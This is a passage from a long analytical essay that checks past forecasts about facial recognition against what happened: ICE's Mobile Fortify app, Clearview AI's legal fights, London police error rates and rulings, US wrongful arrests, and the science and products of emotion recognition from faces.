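The American government gained the same ability without scraping, because it already had the photographs. Mobile Fortify is a phone app for agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An agent points the phone at someone and gets their name, date of birth, nationality and whether a judge has ordered their deportation, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reported that the government databases behind the app held over 1.2 billion face images by February 2026.

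Agents had used ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to officials cited in MEAWW's *ICE turns to Border Patrol's mobile facial recognition tech* (2026). People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens, according to an official document cited in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Just Futures Law's legal briefing *Mobile Fortify* (2026) cites a report that the app misidentified one woman twice. ICE plans to extend the technology to potentially more than a thousand police agencies (Cox, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026), and some local officers had it by June (Anderson, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, 2026).

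Consumers can now buy camera glasses, but face recognition is not yet an official feature. People have already used Meta's glasses in experiments that exposed strangers' personal details, according to Android Authority's *Meta could soon bring facial recognition to its smart glasses* (2026). In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta planned to add a feature called "Name Tag", possibly that year. Meta judged in an internal memo that the American political climate made it a good time to launch, according to ARY News' *Meta plans facial recognition for smart glasses as early as this year* (2026).

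In June 2026, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that Meta had put unreleased face-recognition code into its phone app. Meta removed the code a day later and called the work exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*. Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses* reported that the code compared faces with a database stored on the wearer's phone. That design seems better suited to recognising acquaintances than to naming any passer-by.

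### Why holding back did not keep the tool from the public

The big companies' reluctance could protect people only if nobody else could assemble the parts. The campus experiment had already shown that three academics could, using a program on the open market, rented computers and photographs that Facebook left open to strangers. It was still reasonable for most of the 2010s to hope that this reluctance protected people, because the companies had the photographs and many of the best engineers. Google's refusal removed one potential seller but left the photographs where they were. Buying PittPatt made no lasting difference either, since dozens of other developers had face recognition programs by 2018.

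Kashmir Hill, the journalist who exposed Clearview, called its achievement "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one" in Harvard Gazette's *How facial recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties* (2023). This is right about the company, which did what Google and Facebook had declined to do, but Clearview also depended on recent improvements in facial recognition software. With the software of 2010, a search of three billion images would have produced a huge number of false matches.

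The smaller companies also had scruples, but about different customers, so both governments and the public still had a supplier. NTechLab stopped serving the public and sold to governments, while FindClone's developers sold to the public and said they were unlikely to sell to the state.

Restraint by large companies did have some effect. Someone who wants to name a stranger still has to find a specialist site and usually pay, instead of just pointing a phone camera at them. That depends on the companies continuing to hold back. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion face templates, but less than five years later its parent company was putting new face recognition code on people's phones.

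### Scoring the forecasts

It is now technically possible to identify a stranger from a photograph, as Schmidt forecast, but only if the person has pictures online. The 95% figure attributed to him in 2010 was too high, since FindFace's own makers claimed only 70% six years later. The version of his forecast that gave 50% was plausible for its time.

The timing is harder to score because "soon" is not a specific date. FindFace opened nearly five years after Schmidt's remark, and Clearview's app came about a year after that, so the forecast looks right if "soon" means five years and too early if it means two. Anyone checking in 2014, when NameTag was still a demonstration, would probably have marked it wrong.

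Schmidt was right that some company would release such a tool, though a release by any company would have made his forecast correct. Acquisti and colleagues named a source that seemed more likely, but they were mostly wrong. The sellers were start-ups that owned no photographs and took them from the large companies' sites. The researchers were right, however, that ordinary people would be able to search for one another.

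### What the law has changed

France's regulator fined Clearview €20 million, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview responded to the French fine that it had no clients or presence in France and that European data law did not apply to it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. Surfshark (2026) found that by June 2026 four European authorities had penalised the company and it had ignored them all. The claimed size of its database grew from three billion images to more than 50 billion between 2020 and 2024, while the cases were under way.

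Britain's Upper Tribunal has rejected the jurisdiction argument. ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) explains that companies monitoring the behaviour of British residents fall under British data law wherever they are based. The regulator may therefore act, but it still has to collect from a company with nothing in the country. The Dutch authority has also threatened to fine Clearview's customers (Fortune, 2024), which may work better because it can collect from them.

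A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, under an Illinois privacy law, barred businesses and private individuals from using Clearview's database, according to Marketplace's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023). Police were still using it widely a year later. A separate class action ended in 2025 with the plaintiffs receiving a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million. They can cash it in if Clearview lists its shares or is wound up, so they now benefit if the company does well. Clearview could not afford a cash payment, according to The Record's *Clearview AI settles class-action privacy lawsuit worth an estimated $50 million*. In September 2025 ICE signed a contract with Clearview, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

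## Did police face recognition perform and spread as forecast?

ICE's phone app is part of a wider police use of face recognition that campaigners had warned about for years. The most detailed forecasts came in October 2016 from *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), a Georgetown University law school report that drew on records requests to more than 100 American police agencies. It found that at least 26 states let police search driving-licence photographs by face, which put about 117 million adults, nearly half the adult population, in a police face recognition network.

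They expected live face recognition to "become commonplace" as the technology improved, and thought it would probably reach major American cities. They warned that mistaken matches could send innocent people to jail, and that the errors would affect African Americans most. They called police use of the technology "inevitable" and asked for laws to limit it rather than a ban.

Their evidence for live scanning was thin. Only the Los Angeles police said openly that they did it. Four other agencies had bought suitable equipment or said in writing that they wanted it, and one of those, in the Seattle area, eventually adopted a manual that forbade connecting the software to live cameras. Accuracy was also poor in a 2006–07 experiment at Mainz railway station in Germany, where the software recognised between 17% and 29% of the people it was meant to find. The chief executive of Taser, the leading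 maker of police body cameras, told reporters that those cameras would eventually recognise faces live, but gave no date.

Live scanning reached American streets more slowly and more quietly than Garvie and colleagues at Georgetown expected. Most American forces kept to searching for a suspect's face after a crime. From early 2023, New Orleans police received alerts from a private camera network that compared passers-by with a watchlist, which the public learned only from reporters in 2025. London came closest to the Georgetown forecast.

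### The dispute over the London trials

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) tried live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. When the software raised an alert, officers in a control room or van compared the passer-by's picture with the watchlist photo and decided whether to send a colleague to stop the person.

The British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch used freedom of information requests to find out how often the alerts were right. Its 2018 report, *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing*, reported that the Met's system had correctly identified two people and wrongly identified 102, so 98% of its alerts were false. Neither of the people correctly identified was a wanted criminal. One should not have been on the watchlist, and the other was on a list related to mental health.

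The 98% figure was correct, but it mostly reflected one weekend. In the Met's trial data, 96 of the 104 alerts at its first three events came from the Notting Hill Carnival of August 2017. According to Big Brother Watch's *"Dangerous and inaccurate" police facial recognition exposed* (2018), 95 people were misidentified there. The Met later switched to software it considered more accurate.

South Wales Police had more data and did little better. Big Brother Watch counted 2,451 wrong matches, or 91% of the total, and 15 arrests. It put the arrests at 0.005% of matches, but 15 out of roughly 2,700 is about 0.56%. It apparently added a percent sign to the fraction, 0.0056, without multiplying by 100.

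The Met did not accept that its alerts were false positives. It told the BBC that officers made further checks after each alert, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. Those checks can limit the harm, since a wrong match that an officer dismisses in the van does the passer-by very little harm, but the match is still a false positive.

Two University of Essex researchers then observed the last six trials in full, between June 2018 and February 2019, for *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). They sat with the officers who received the alerts, attended briefings and followed each alert to its outcome. Of the 42 alerts eligible for analysis, officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people. They lost four in the crowd and stopped 22, of whom 14 had been misidentified and eight correctly identified.

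The press turned these figures into a single error rate. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was "81 per cent inaccurate", which counts every alert except the eight confirmed matches as wrong. Fussey and Murray had warned against that reading, because nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people. The error rate was 81% (34 of 42) if all 20 were wrong matches and 33% (14 of 42) if all 20 were correct. The true rate is probably near the top of that range, since officers rejected most of the 20 after comparing the pictures.

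The officers' own record suggests some caution about that guess. Police forces had presented human review as the safeguard against software errors, but the London officers judged 26 alerts credible and at least 14 of those were wrong. Garvie and colleagues had forecast this weakness in 2016, citing a study in which Australian passport staff made the right decision about a match only half the time, no better than students. Fussey and Murray also noticed a presumption among officers that an alert should lead to a stop.

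The Met publicly attacked the findings, although it had seen a draft and declined its right of reply. The sample size would have been a better objection. Forty-two alerts over six days are too few to establish an error rate with any precision, and the cameras and the watchlist's criteria and size all changed between trials. The trials also had no clear plan for testing whether the technology helped the police, so they could not have answered that question even if every alert had been correct.

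### Ten false alerts and three million faces

In the year to September 2025 the Met's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised 2,077 alerts. Ten of the alerts were false and the deployments led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The ten errors give two very different rates:

10 ÷ 2,077 = 0.48% of alerts

10 ÷ 3,147,436 = 0.0003% of faces

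The first figure is 100% minus the precision. The second is effectively the false positive rate, and it is about 1,500 times smaller because there were about 1,500 faces for every alert.

Big Brother Watch counted errors per alert because it was concerned with the people police might stop, while the Met counted errors per face because it wanted to show how little the cameras trouble a crowd. Both measures are legitimate, but almost any system looks good when errors are counted per face. At the 2017 Carnival, 95 of the 96 alerts were wrong. If the cameras had scanned about 293,000 faces that year, as they did at the 2026 Carnival, those 95 errors would have come to 0.03% of faces, and the Met could have advertised an accuracy of 99.97%.

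Counting errors per alert throughout makes the change easy to see. The 2026 figures run up to 7 September and are summed from the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a public log of every deployment.

| Met deployments | Alerts | Known to be wrong | Share of alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three events, 2016–17 | 104 | 102 | 98% |
| Six observed trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 14, with 20 unchecked | 33% to 81% |
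| September 2024 to September 2025 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.48% |
| January to early September 2026 | 2,435 | 13 | 0.53% |

The Carnival offers the fairest comparison because the event and the kind of crowd are the same. Over the 2026 weekend, the log lists 221 alerts, one of them false, with a watchlist about 35 times as long as in 2017. That works out to about 5.5 billion comparisons between a passing face and a face on the list.

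The Met keeps the log itself and counted nearly 40 alerts in 2026 as true without confirming them. Even if all of these were wrong, the error rate would be about 2%. The 98% figure, if taken in 2018 as a forecast of how live face recognition would perform, proved badly wrong within a few years. Much of the improvement came from better software, built on neural networks that had already transformed laboratory results. A strict threshold also helped.

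Big Brother Watch stopped emphasising the share of alerts that were wrong once that figure had become favourable to the police. It objected instead that most people flagged were not wanted for arrest and that 80% of those wrongly flagged were black (Big Brother Watch, 2025).

The objection about arrests is correct, since there were 2,067 correct alerts but only 962 arrests, so more than half of the correct alerts did not lead to one. The watchlist also includes people the police want to check on, such as sex offenders under court orders. In July 2025 an alert in Lewisham led officers to a registered sex offender who was using a private browser in breach of such an order, and he was jailed for 20 months. An alert can therefore be useful without an arrest, but the Met's claim that it is catching "criminals who were wanted" applies to fewer than half of the people its cameras flag.

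The objection about race rests on ten false alerts, eight of which involved black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant, BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reported. Whether that is right depends on how many of the people scanned were black. Black people made up 13.5% of Londoners in the 2021 census, but the Met often sends its cameras to areas where the share is higher. If 40% of the scanned faces belonged to black people and errors fell on everyone equally, eight or more of the alerts would involve black people in about one in 80 years with ten false alerts. If the share was 50%, it would happen in about one in 18. The imbalance is therefore easy to dismiss as chance only if about half of the people scanned were black.

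Black people could face a higher risk of false alerts even if the software treated all faces alike. The software compares every passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, and it is most likely to confuse strangers of the same ethnicity, sex and age. If black people are over-represented on the list, a black passer-by is compared with more potential lookalikes. Big Brother Watch's investigations lead made a similar point about the watchlist in the South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Better software would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

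### The wanted people whom the cameras missed

Neither ratio includes wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. The Met's log records true alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but not misses, and Big Brother Watch's criticisms concern the innocent people scanned. Without the miss rate, nobody can tell whether the cameras catch nearly all the wanted people who pass them or only a minority. With 2,067 correct alerts, a 10% miss rate would mean about 230 missed people, and a 50% miss rate would mean 2,067.

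The omission matters because a strict threshold, such as the 0.64 recorded in the Met's log for every deployment in 2026, reduces false alerts but increases misses. A very low rate of false alerts benefits passers-by, but it is little evidence of how well the system finds the people police are looking for.

Police can measure on a real street how often a system misses people on its watchlist. During the London trials, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) kept a second, "blue" watchlist of police officers and technical staff to monitor how the system performed when they walked past. Berlin tested its system on a watchlist of volunteers. The Met also relies on laboratory evidence, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026) cites tests in which the National Physical Laboratory found the system accurate and balanced between ethnic groups and sexes at the thresholds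 the Met uses. Wanted people probably show their faces to a camera less clearly than test subjects do, and the Met puts up signs that warn them where the cameras are.

Even a full count of hits and misses would not show how much the cameras helped the police. Some of the 962 people would have been arrested anyway. Others probably would not, such as a man the courts had wanted for nearly ten years before the cameras caught him at the 2025 Carnival. Zoë Garbett, a Green councillor in Hackney, complained to the South East Londoner that the Met reports outputs but has published little analysis of costs and benefits, a gap that Fussey and Murray identified in 2019.

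### What the High Court decided

On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge station flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker who tries to keep young people away from violence, after mistaking him for his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. The software's mistake was understandable because brothers often look alike. The officers' decision to continue despite their doubts is an example of the presumption to intervene that Fussey and Murray had described five years earlier.

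Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court and lost on both grounds in April 2026. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, responded that the technology "works" and that the court had confirmed its use was lawful, but the ruling was much narrower. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) wrote that they were not concerned with the merits of live face recognition. They decided only whether the Met's written policy left individual officers so much freedom over where to use the cameras that the result was arbitrary. The claimants had not argued that the use of the cameras was disproportionate, and Page (2026) points out in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

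Fussey and Murray wrote in 2019 that a court would quite possibly find the Met's trials unlawful. No court ever ruled on the trials, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found against South Wales Police, largely because its rules left officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. Thompson's original claim challenged the policy that the Met had in force when officers stopped him. The Met then rewrote the policy, paid him a settlement, and won the court case over the new version. The forecast was right about the weakness of the early rules, but the police fixed them and kept using the technology.

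The cameras spread much faster after that. The Met used them about 250 times between January and early September 2026, compared with ten times in the whole trial period. In August 2025 it announced that it would double its deployments, citing a £260 million budget shortfall and the loss of 1,400 officers. Garvie and colleagues expected cheaper and better technology to drive the spread, and it did, but in London a shortage of money for officers also contributed.

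### Wrongful arrests

The Met says it has arrested nobody because of a false alert. The American record is worse, though the wrongful arrests there came from searches run after a crime rather than from live cameras.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Investigators had searched a state database with a blurry picture from the shop's security camera, and the software had listed his old driving-licence photograph as a possible match. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody. His was the first case the American public heard about, although police in New Jersey had already jailed another black man, Nijeer Parks, for ten days in 2019 after a false match. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she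 was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

The software returned the wrong person in all of these cases. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, and American police generally describe the results as leads rather than evidence. What the police did next turned these bad leads into arrests.

The most common mistake was asking a witness to confirm the match. The software has already searched millions of photographs for the face most like the one in the picture, so if police put that face among five others and ask a witness which looks most like the culprit, the witness will naturally choose it. The witness is then repeating the software's comparison, not confirming it independently. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint would be independent evidence, and in several cases a quick check of that kind would have cleared the suspect.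 In 2024 Detroit settled with Williams and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face search, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

Police practice doesn't explain why most of the known victims are black. Garvie and colleagues offered an explanation in 2016. In a study that an FBI expert co-wrote, one commercial program failed to find 19% of black people who were in the database, against 11% of white people. When the software misses the right person, innocent people move up the list of possible matches. Garvie and colleagues also pointed out that police arrest black Americans at disproportionately high rates, so black people are overrepresented in databases of police photographs. The best programs now miss far fewer people of any group when the photographs are good, but stills from shop cameras are poor photographs.

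The harm in this warning did occur, but Garvie and colleagues did not forecast a number of wrongful arrests, so nobody can say whether they expected too many or too few. By early 2025 reporters had documented at least eight in the United States, a small total for a technology that police use thousands of times a month. That total is a minimum, because suspects often never learn that a face search led police to them. In 2016 the public defender in Pinellas County, Florida, said that the sheriff's office had never disclosed a face search to the defence, although it was running about 8,000 a month.

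The Georgetown researchers put live scanning in their highest risk category and considered it less accurate than other uses of face recognition. Their main worry was privacy, and London's experience supports it, since police there scan more than three million faces a year to find about two thousand people. For wrongful arrests, however, live scanning turned out to be less risky than searching stored photos for a suspect. London's watchlist has fewer than 20,000 people on it, its software alerts officers only to strong matches, and an officer can check a person's identity on the spot. Detroit police searched a far larger collection with a poor picture, got a list of names regardless of its quality, and had days to become convinced they had the right person.

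### Bans and their reversal

In at least some places, Garvie and colleagues were too pessimistic when they called police use inevitable. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using face recognition. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, followed within months, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020. Forecasters extrapolating from those two years would have expected bans to cover much of urban America by now.

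That forecast would have overshot, because some places soon reversed their restrictions. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in July 2022. The private cameras began sending alerts to its police the following year. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval, then let them use it again from July 2022. Its new law requires software that has found the right person at least 98% of the time in a NIST test. Leading programs have met that standard on portraits since 2018, so the requirement does little to protect people when police are trying to match a blurry picture.

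Local opposition in London had even less effect, because councils do not control the police. Newham's council voted unanimously in 2023 to suspend live face recognition, but the Met and the Home Office ignored the vote, according to the South East Londoner. Islington's council asked for a suspension in July 2024, and the newspaper found no deployments there in 2025. The Met's 2026 log lists deployments in the borough again, at Angel in April and June and at Highbury Corner in August.

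The European Union went furthest in restricting live face recognition by law. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban all use of it in public places. The final AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans police from using it there except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent terrorist attack or threat to life, and to locate suspects in certain serious crimes listed in the act. A member state must pass its own law before using these exceptions, and a judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use.

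Britain still has no statute written specifically for police face recognition. The government promised one in the King's Speech of 2026 as part of a Police Reform Bill, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. The bill would create a single regulator and set out when police may use the technology. Big Brother Watch and Statewatch, which belong to a coalition against the cameras, want Parliament to impose much tighter limits. If the bill passes, the law will come about ten years after the Met first set up its cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival.

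## Did machines learn to read emotions and detect lies from faces?

In the 2010s, companies and analysts forecast that ordinary devices would soon read emotions from faces, and governments in the United States and Europe paid for systems meant to catch liars and terrorists in much the same way. Software did become good at detecting facial movements, but the forecasts failed mainly because those movements reveal much less about feelings than the forecasters assumed. Emotion readings are also harder to check than police face recognition matches, because there is no record of how a stranger feels.

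### Forecasts with deadlines

The best-known forecaster was Rana el Kaliouby, a computer scientist who co-founded the MIT Media Lab spin-off Affectiva. In *This app knows how you feel* (2015), a talk filmed that May, she demonstrated software that tracked a volunteer's smile. She predicted that in five years "all our devices are going to have an emotion chip", according to the transcript from NPR (2015). She imagined a fridge that locks itself when its owner is stressed and a phone that detects that its owner has not laughed for four days.

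She repeated the forecast in June 2017, this time with a deadline of three to five years, as De La Cruz (2017) reported in *How Affectiva's Rana el Kaliouby Is Engineering Emotional Intelligence*. That October, two years after her original forecast, she wrote in MIT Technology Review's *We Need Computers with Empathy* (2017) that she expected the technologies around us to become emotion-aware within the next five years.

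The market analyst firm Gartner (2018) predicted in January 2018 that by 2022 personal devices would know more about a person's emotional state than the person's own family. In October 2019 Gartner (2019) predicted that by 2024 AI that identifies emotions would influence more than half of the online advertisements people see.

Meanwhile, large technology companies were selling the capability as if it already existed. Microsoft said in 2015 that its software could recognise eight emotional states from "universal" facial expressions, according to the Daily Herald's *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20B industry*. In 2019 Amazon said its software could now detect fear, according to ITPro's *Amazon claims AWS Rekognition can now detect fear*.

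### How the software gets from a face to an emotion

Affectiva's software finds the face in the picture and marks points such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. It then looks for changes in the skin's texture, such as new wrinkles, and works out which parts of the face have moved. Developers usually describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system divides visible facial movements into numbered action units, such as raising the corners of the lips (unit 12), raising the cheeks (unit 6) and lowering the brows (unit 4).

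The last step is to infer an emotion from the movements. Under the usual scheme, units 6 and 12 together count as happiness, and units 4, 5, 7 and 23 together (roughly, a scowl with tightened lips) count as anger. Some programs skip the action units and learn to label pictures with emotions directly.

Developers of emotion-recognition software need thousands of labelled pictures. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* describes two ways of getting them. One product, Emoreader, used 72,800 pictures of 3,092 actors, whose real feelings had nothing to do with the labels. Affectiva paid trained coders to mark whether faces showed disgust, but the coders could not know what the people in the pictures felt.

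When coders label the test pictures, the test measures whether the software agrees with onlookers, so software could score 99% while being wrong about how most of the people felt. For example, a coder might label a woman's polite smile at a bad joke "happy", and a developer might use that picture to train the software. If the software then labels a similar polite smile "happy", and another coder has done the same, the test counts the answer as correct.

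Software is fairly good at detecting facial movements, the first step in reading emotions from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that the software's agreement with expert coders was above 90% for well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest with everyday pictures, accuracy was below 83%. The F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real movements that the software finds, was below 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 is more informative here because most faces lack any given movement, so a program that never reported one would have high accuracy but an F1 score of zero.

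These figures are from 2019, and Barrett and colleagues expected the software to improve. But better detection of facial movements would not fix the last step, inferring emotions from those movements.

### How often people scowl when they are angry

The Association for Psychological Science asked Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and four other researchers to examine whether faces reveal emotions. Over two years, they reviewed more than 1,000 studies. Their main figures come from a pooled analysis by Duran and Fernández-Dols of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. In a typical study, researchers show people something meant to provoke an emotion, ask them what they feel and record how their faces move.

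On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Barrett put the share for anger at about 25% in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns*. The rest of the time, angry people may cry, smile or do something else with their faces.

A low share would matter less if people scowled only when angry, but they also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Most studies don't report how often people scowl when they aren't angry, so nobody can calculate how often a scowl means anger. As a made-up example, suppose a woman is angry 5% of the time, and she scowls in 25% of her angry moments and 5% of the others. In 10,000 moments, she would scowl in 125 of the 500 when she is angry and 475 of the 9,500 when she isn't. A perfect scowl detector that reported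 anger each time would be right 125 times out of 600, or about 21%, and would still miss three-quarters of her angry moments.

Smiles are not reliable signs of emotion either. Psychologists long treated the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match and presumably had reason to be happy. Only 8 of 55 winners produced this smile in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. All eight were interacting with someone at the time. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

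People from different cultures can also read the same expression differently. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western psychologists call fear as a sign of anger or threat.

Actors' expressions vary even though they intend to show an emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions and portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Untrained people asked to pose an emotion, however, come closer to the textbook face than people who are feeling it, so software trained on posed pictures learns to recognise a stereotype.

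No better ground truth is available. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably identifies an emotion. When people are angry, their skin's electrical conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore depend on people's own reports, which are also imperfect because some people can't put their feelings into words.

Faces still carry some information about emotion. In an earlier version of the analysis, people made the expected face more often than chance would predict for every emotion except fear. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, so the face accounts for about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variation in the emotion measure. That could be useful for studying a crowd, but it is a poor basis for judging one person.

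Later work supports this distinction. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly from North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of what viewers reported feeling, more than critics of the technology might have expected, but the differences between individuals were "massive".

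### The industry's reply

El Kaliouby welcomed the 2019 review and told the Daily Herald that she had been working on the same problems since her doctorate. She compared the industry's software to a toddler, who understands simple states but not complex emotions. She also described a client's complaint that Affectiva's software produced no results for advertisements in China. The software had trouble with a slight "politeness smile" that many viewers there wore. The company responded by collecting more faces from more countries and setting separate benchmarks for different cultures. It also began adding other signals, such as tone of voice and gait.

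Affectiva later defended itself at greater length in *Face Value*, an undated post on its blog. It said that it mostly measured more than 20 separate facial movements rather than the six classic emotions. It also said that its analysts knew the context, including which advertisement people were watching and whether a scene was meant to be funny.

There is a good case for using face analysis to test advertisements, because the analyst compares hundreds of viewers watching the same scene, so one person's habit of frowning in concentration largely averages out. *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research* (2020) is also cautiously optimistic about such uses, although it describes the link between faces and feelings as moderate at best.

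But the defence doesn't support the forecasts, because a phone or a fridge usually has one person in view and no analyst who knows what has just happened to them. Adding context also makes it unclear how much the face still contributes.

HireVue is an American company whose software scores recorded job interviews. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The content of the answers mattered most. These are the company's own figures, and HireVue was predicting success at work, not emotion. But if faces had been highly informative about applicants, they should have added more, especially in jobs that involve dealing with people.

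### What happened to the products

HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced the change in January 2021, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* (Maurer, 2021). The company said that software had become better at analysing language, so analysing faces no longer added much. It was also under pressure from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019 about HireVue's claims to measure traits such as "emotional intelligence". EPIC (2021) noted that HireVue acknowledged the public outcry.

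Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking software for cars, bought Affectiva in May 2021 for $73.5 million (Smart Eye, 2021). Affectiva had already begun to move into the car industry.

In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would immediately stop offering emotion labels for faces to new customers and give existing customers a year to stop using them. It cited privacy and the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and said the link between facial expressions and emotions did not hold across regions and groups. It kept such features for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app for blind people.

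In 2026 Amazon still sells software that gives a face an emotion label, such as "happy" or "angry", with a confidence score from 0 to 100. AWS's *Emotion* documentation warns that the label does not determine how the person feels inside, and gives the example of somebody pretending to be sad. The score therefore applies only to the expression, and the product sold in 2019 as able to detect fear in practice detects faces that look afraid.

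Audience research has also survived. Smart Eye's *Annual Report 2025* says that Affectiva's platform has analysed more than 100,000 advertisements, and that a sister product, which also measures eye movements and other signals, processed data from 241,000 participants in 2025.

Drivers turned out to be the bigger market. Smart Eye's software was in more than three million cars by the end of 2025. Its quarterly report, published by MFN in August 2026, gives car revenue of 93 million kronor, up from 42 million a year earlier. Revenue from behavioural research fell from 50 million to 48 million, mainly because of weak hardware sales.

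Developers can check whether software correctly detects that a driver is looking away from the road by comparing its output with a recording. Tiredness is harder to detect, but it has visible signs such as drooping eyelids, and testers can compare the software's warnings with how long the eyes stay closed. Governments also created demand for driver monitoring, which the EU has required in new types of car since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. In 2017 el Kaliouby predicted that a car might detect that its driver was tired and offer to take over the driving, and the first part has come true.

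### Emotion recognition and the law

In 2019, shops, schools and employers were experimenting with emotion recognition, according to Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI at work and in education to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

The law draws directly on the science. Its preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main shortcomings of these systems, the same three problems Barrett and colleagues named in 2019.

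The ban does not stop shops from using emotion recognition on their customers, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk and requires the operator to tell people about them. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, so the ban does not cover monitoring drivers for tiredness. It also does not cover guessing an employee's mood from the text of their emails, because text is not biometric data.

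### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All devices have an emotion chip (el Kaliouby, May 2015) | 2020 | Overshot |
| The same, in three to five years (el Kaliouby, June 2017) | 2020–2022 | Overshot |
| Everyday technology is emotion-aware (el Kaliouby, October 2017) | October 2022 | Overshot, except in some cars |
| Devices know more about your emotions than your family does (Gartner, January 2018) | 2022 | Too vague to score strictly, but overshot on any fair reading |
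| Emotion detection influences over half of the online ads you see (Gartner, October 2019) | 2024 | Almost certainly overshot |

El Kaliouby's forecasts are easy to score because they refer to "all our devices". Even if "emotion chip" includes ordinary software, phones, fridges and televisions were not reading their owners' feelings in 2020 or 2022.

Gartner's forecast about families included a date but didn't specify how to measure the outcome. One test could compare guesses from a person's phone and a family member about how that person felt at random moments with the person's own reports. Phones in 2022 would have produced no guesses. When Apple added mood tracking to the iPhone in 2023, it asked users to record how they felt. Microsoft's withdrawal also came in 2022, the year the forecast fell due.

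The advertising forecast fails on Gartner's own definition of "influence" and probably fails on a looser one. Gartner explained that the word meant tailoring experiences to how customers feel "in a specific purchasing moment", and hardly any advertising does that. On the looser definition, an advertisement counts if its maker tested volunteers' facial reactions to it beforehand. Large brands, which account for many of the advertisements people see, often do this. But 100,000 tested advertisements over more than a decade is a small number when millions of businesses advertise online.

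### Looking for liars and terrorists

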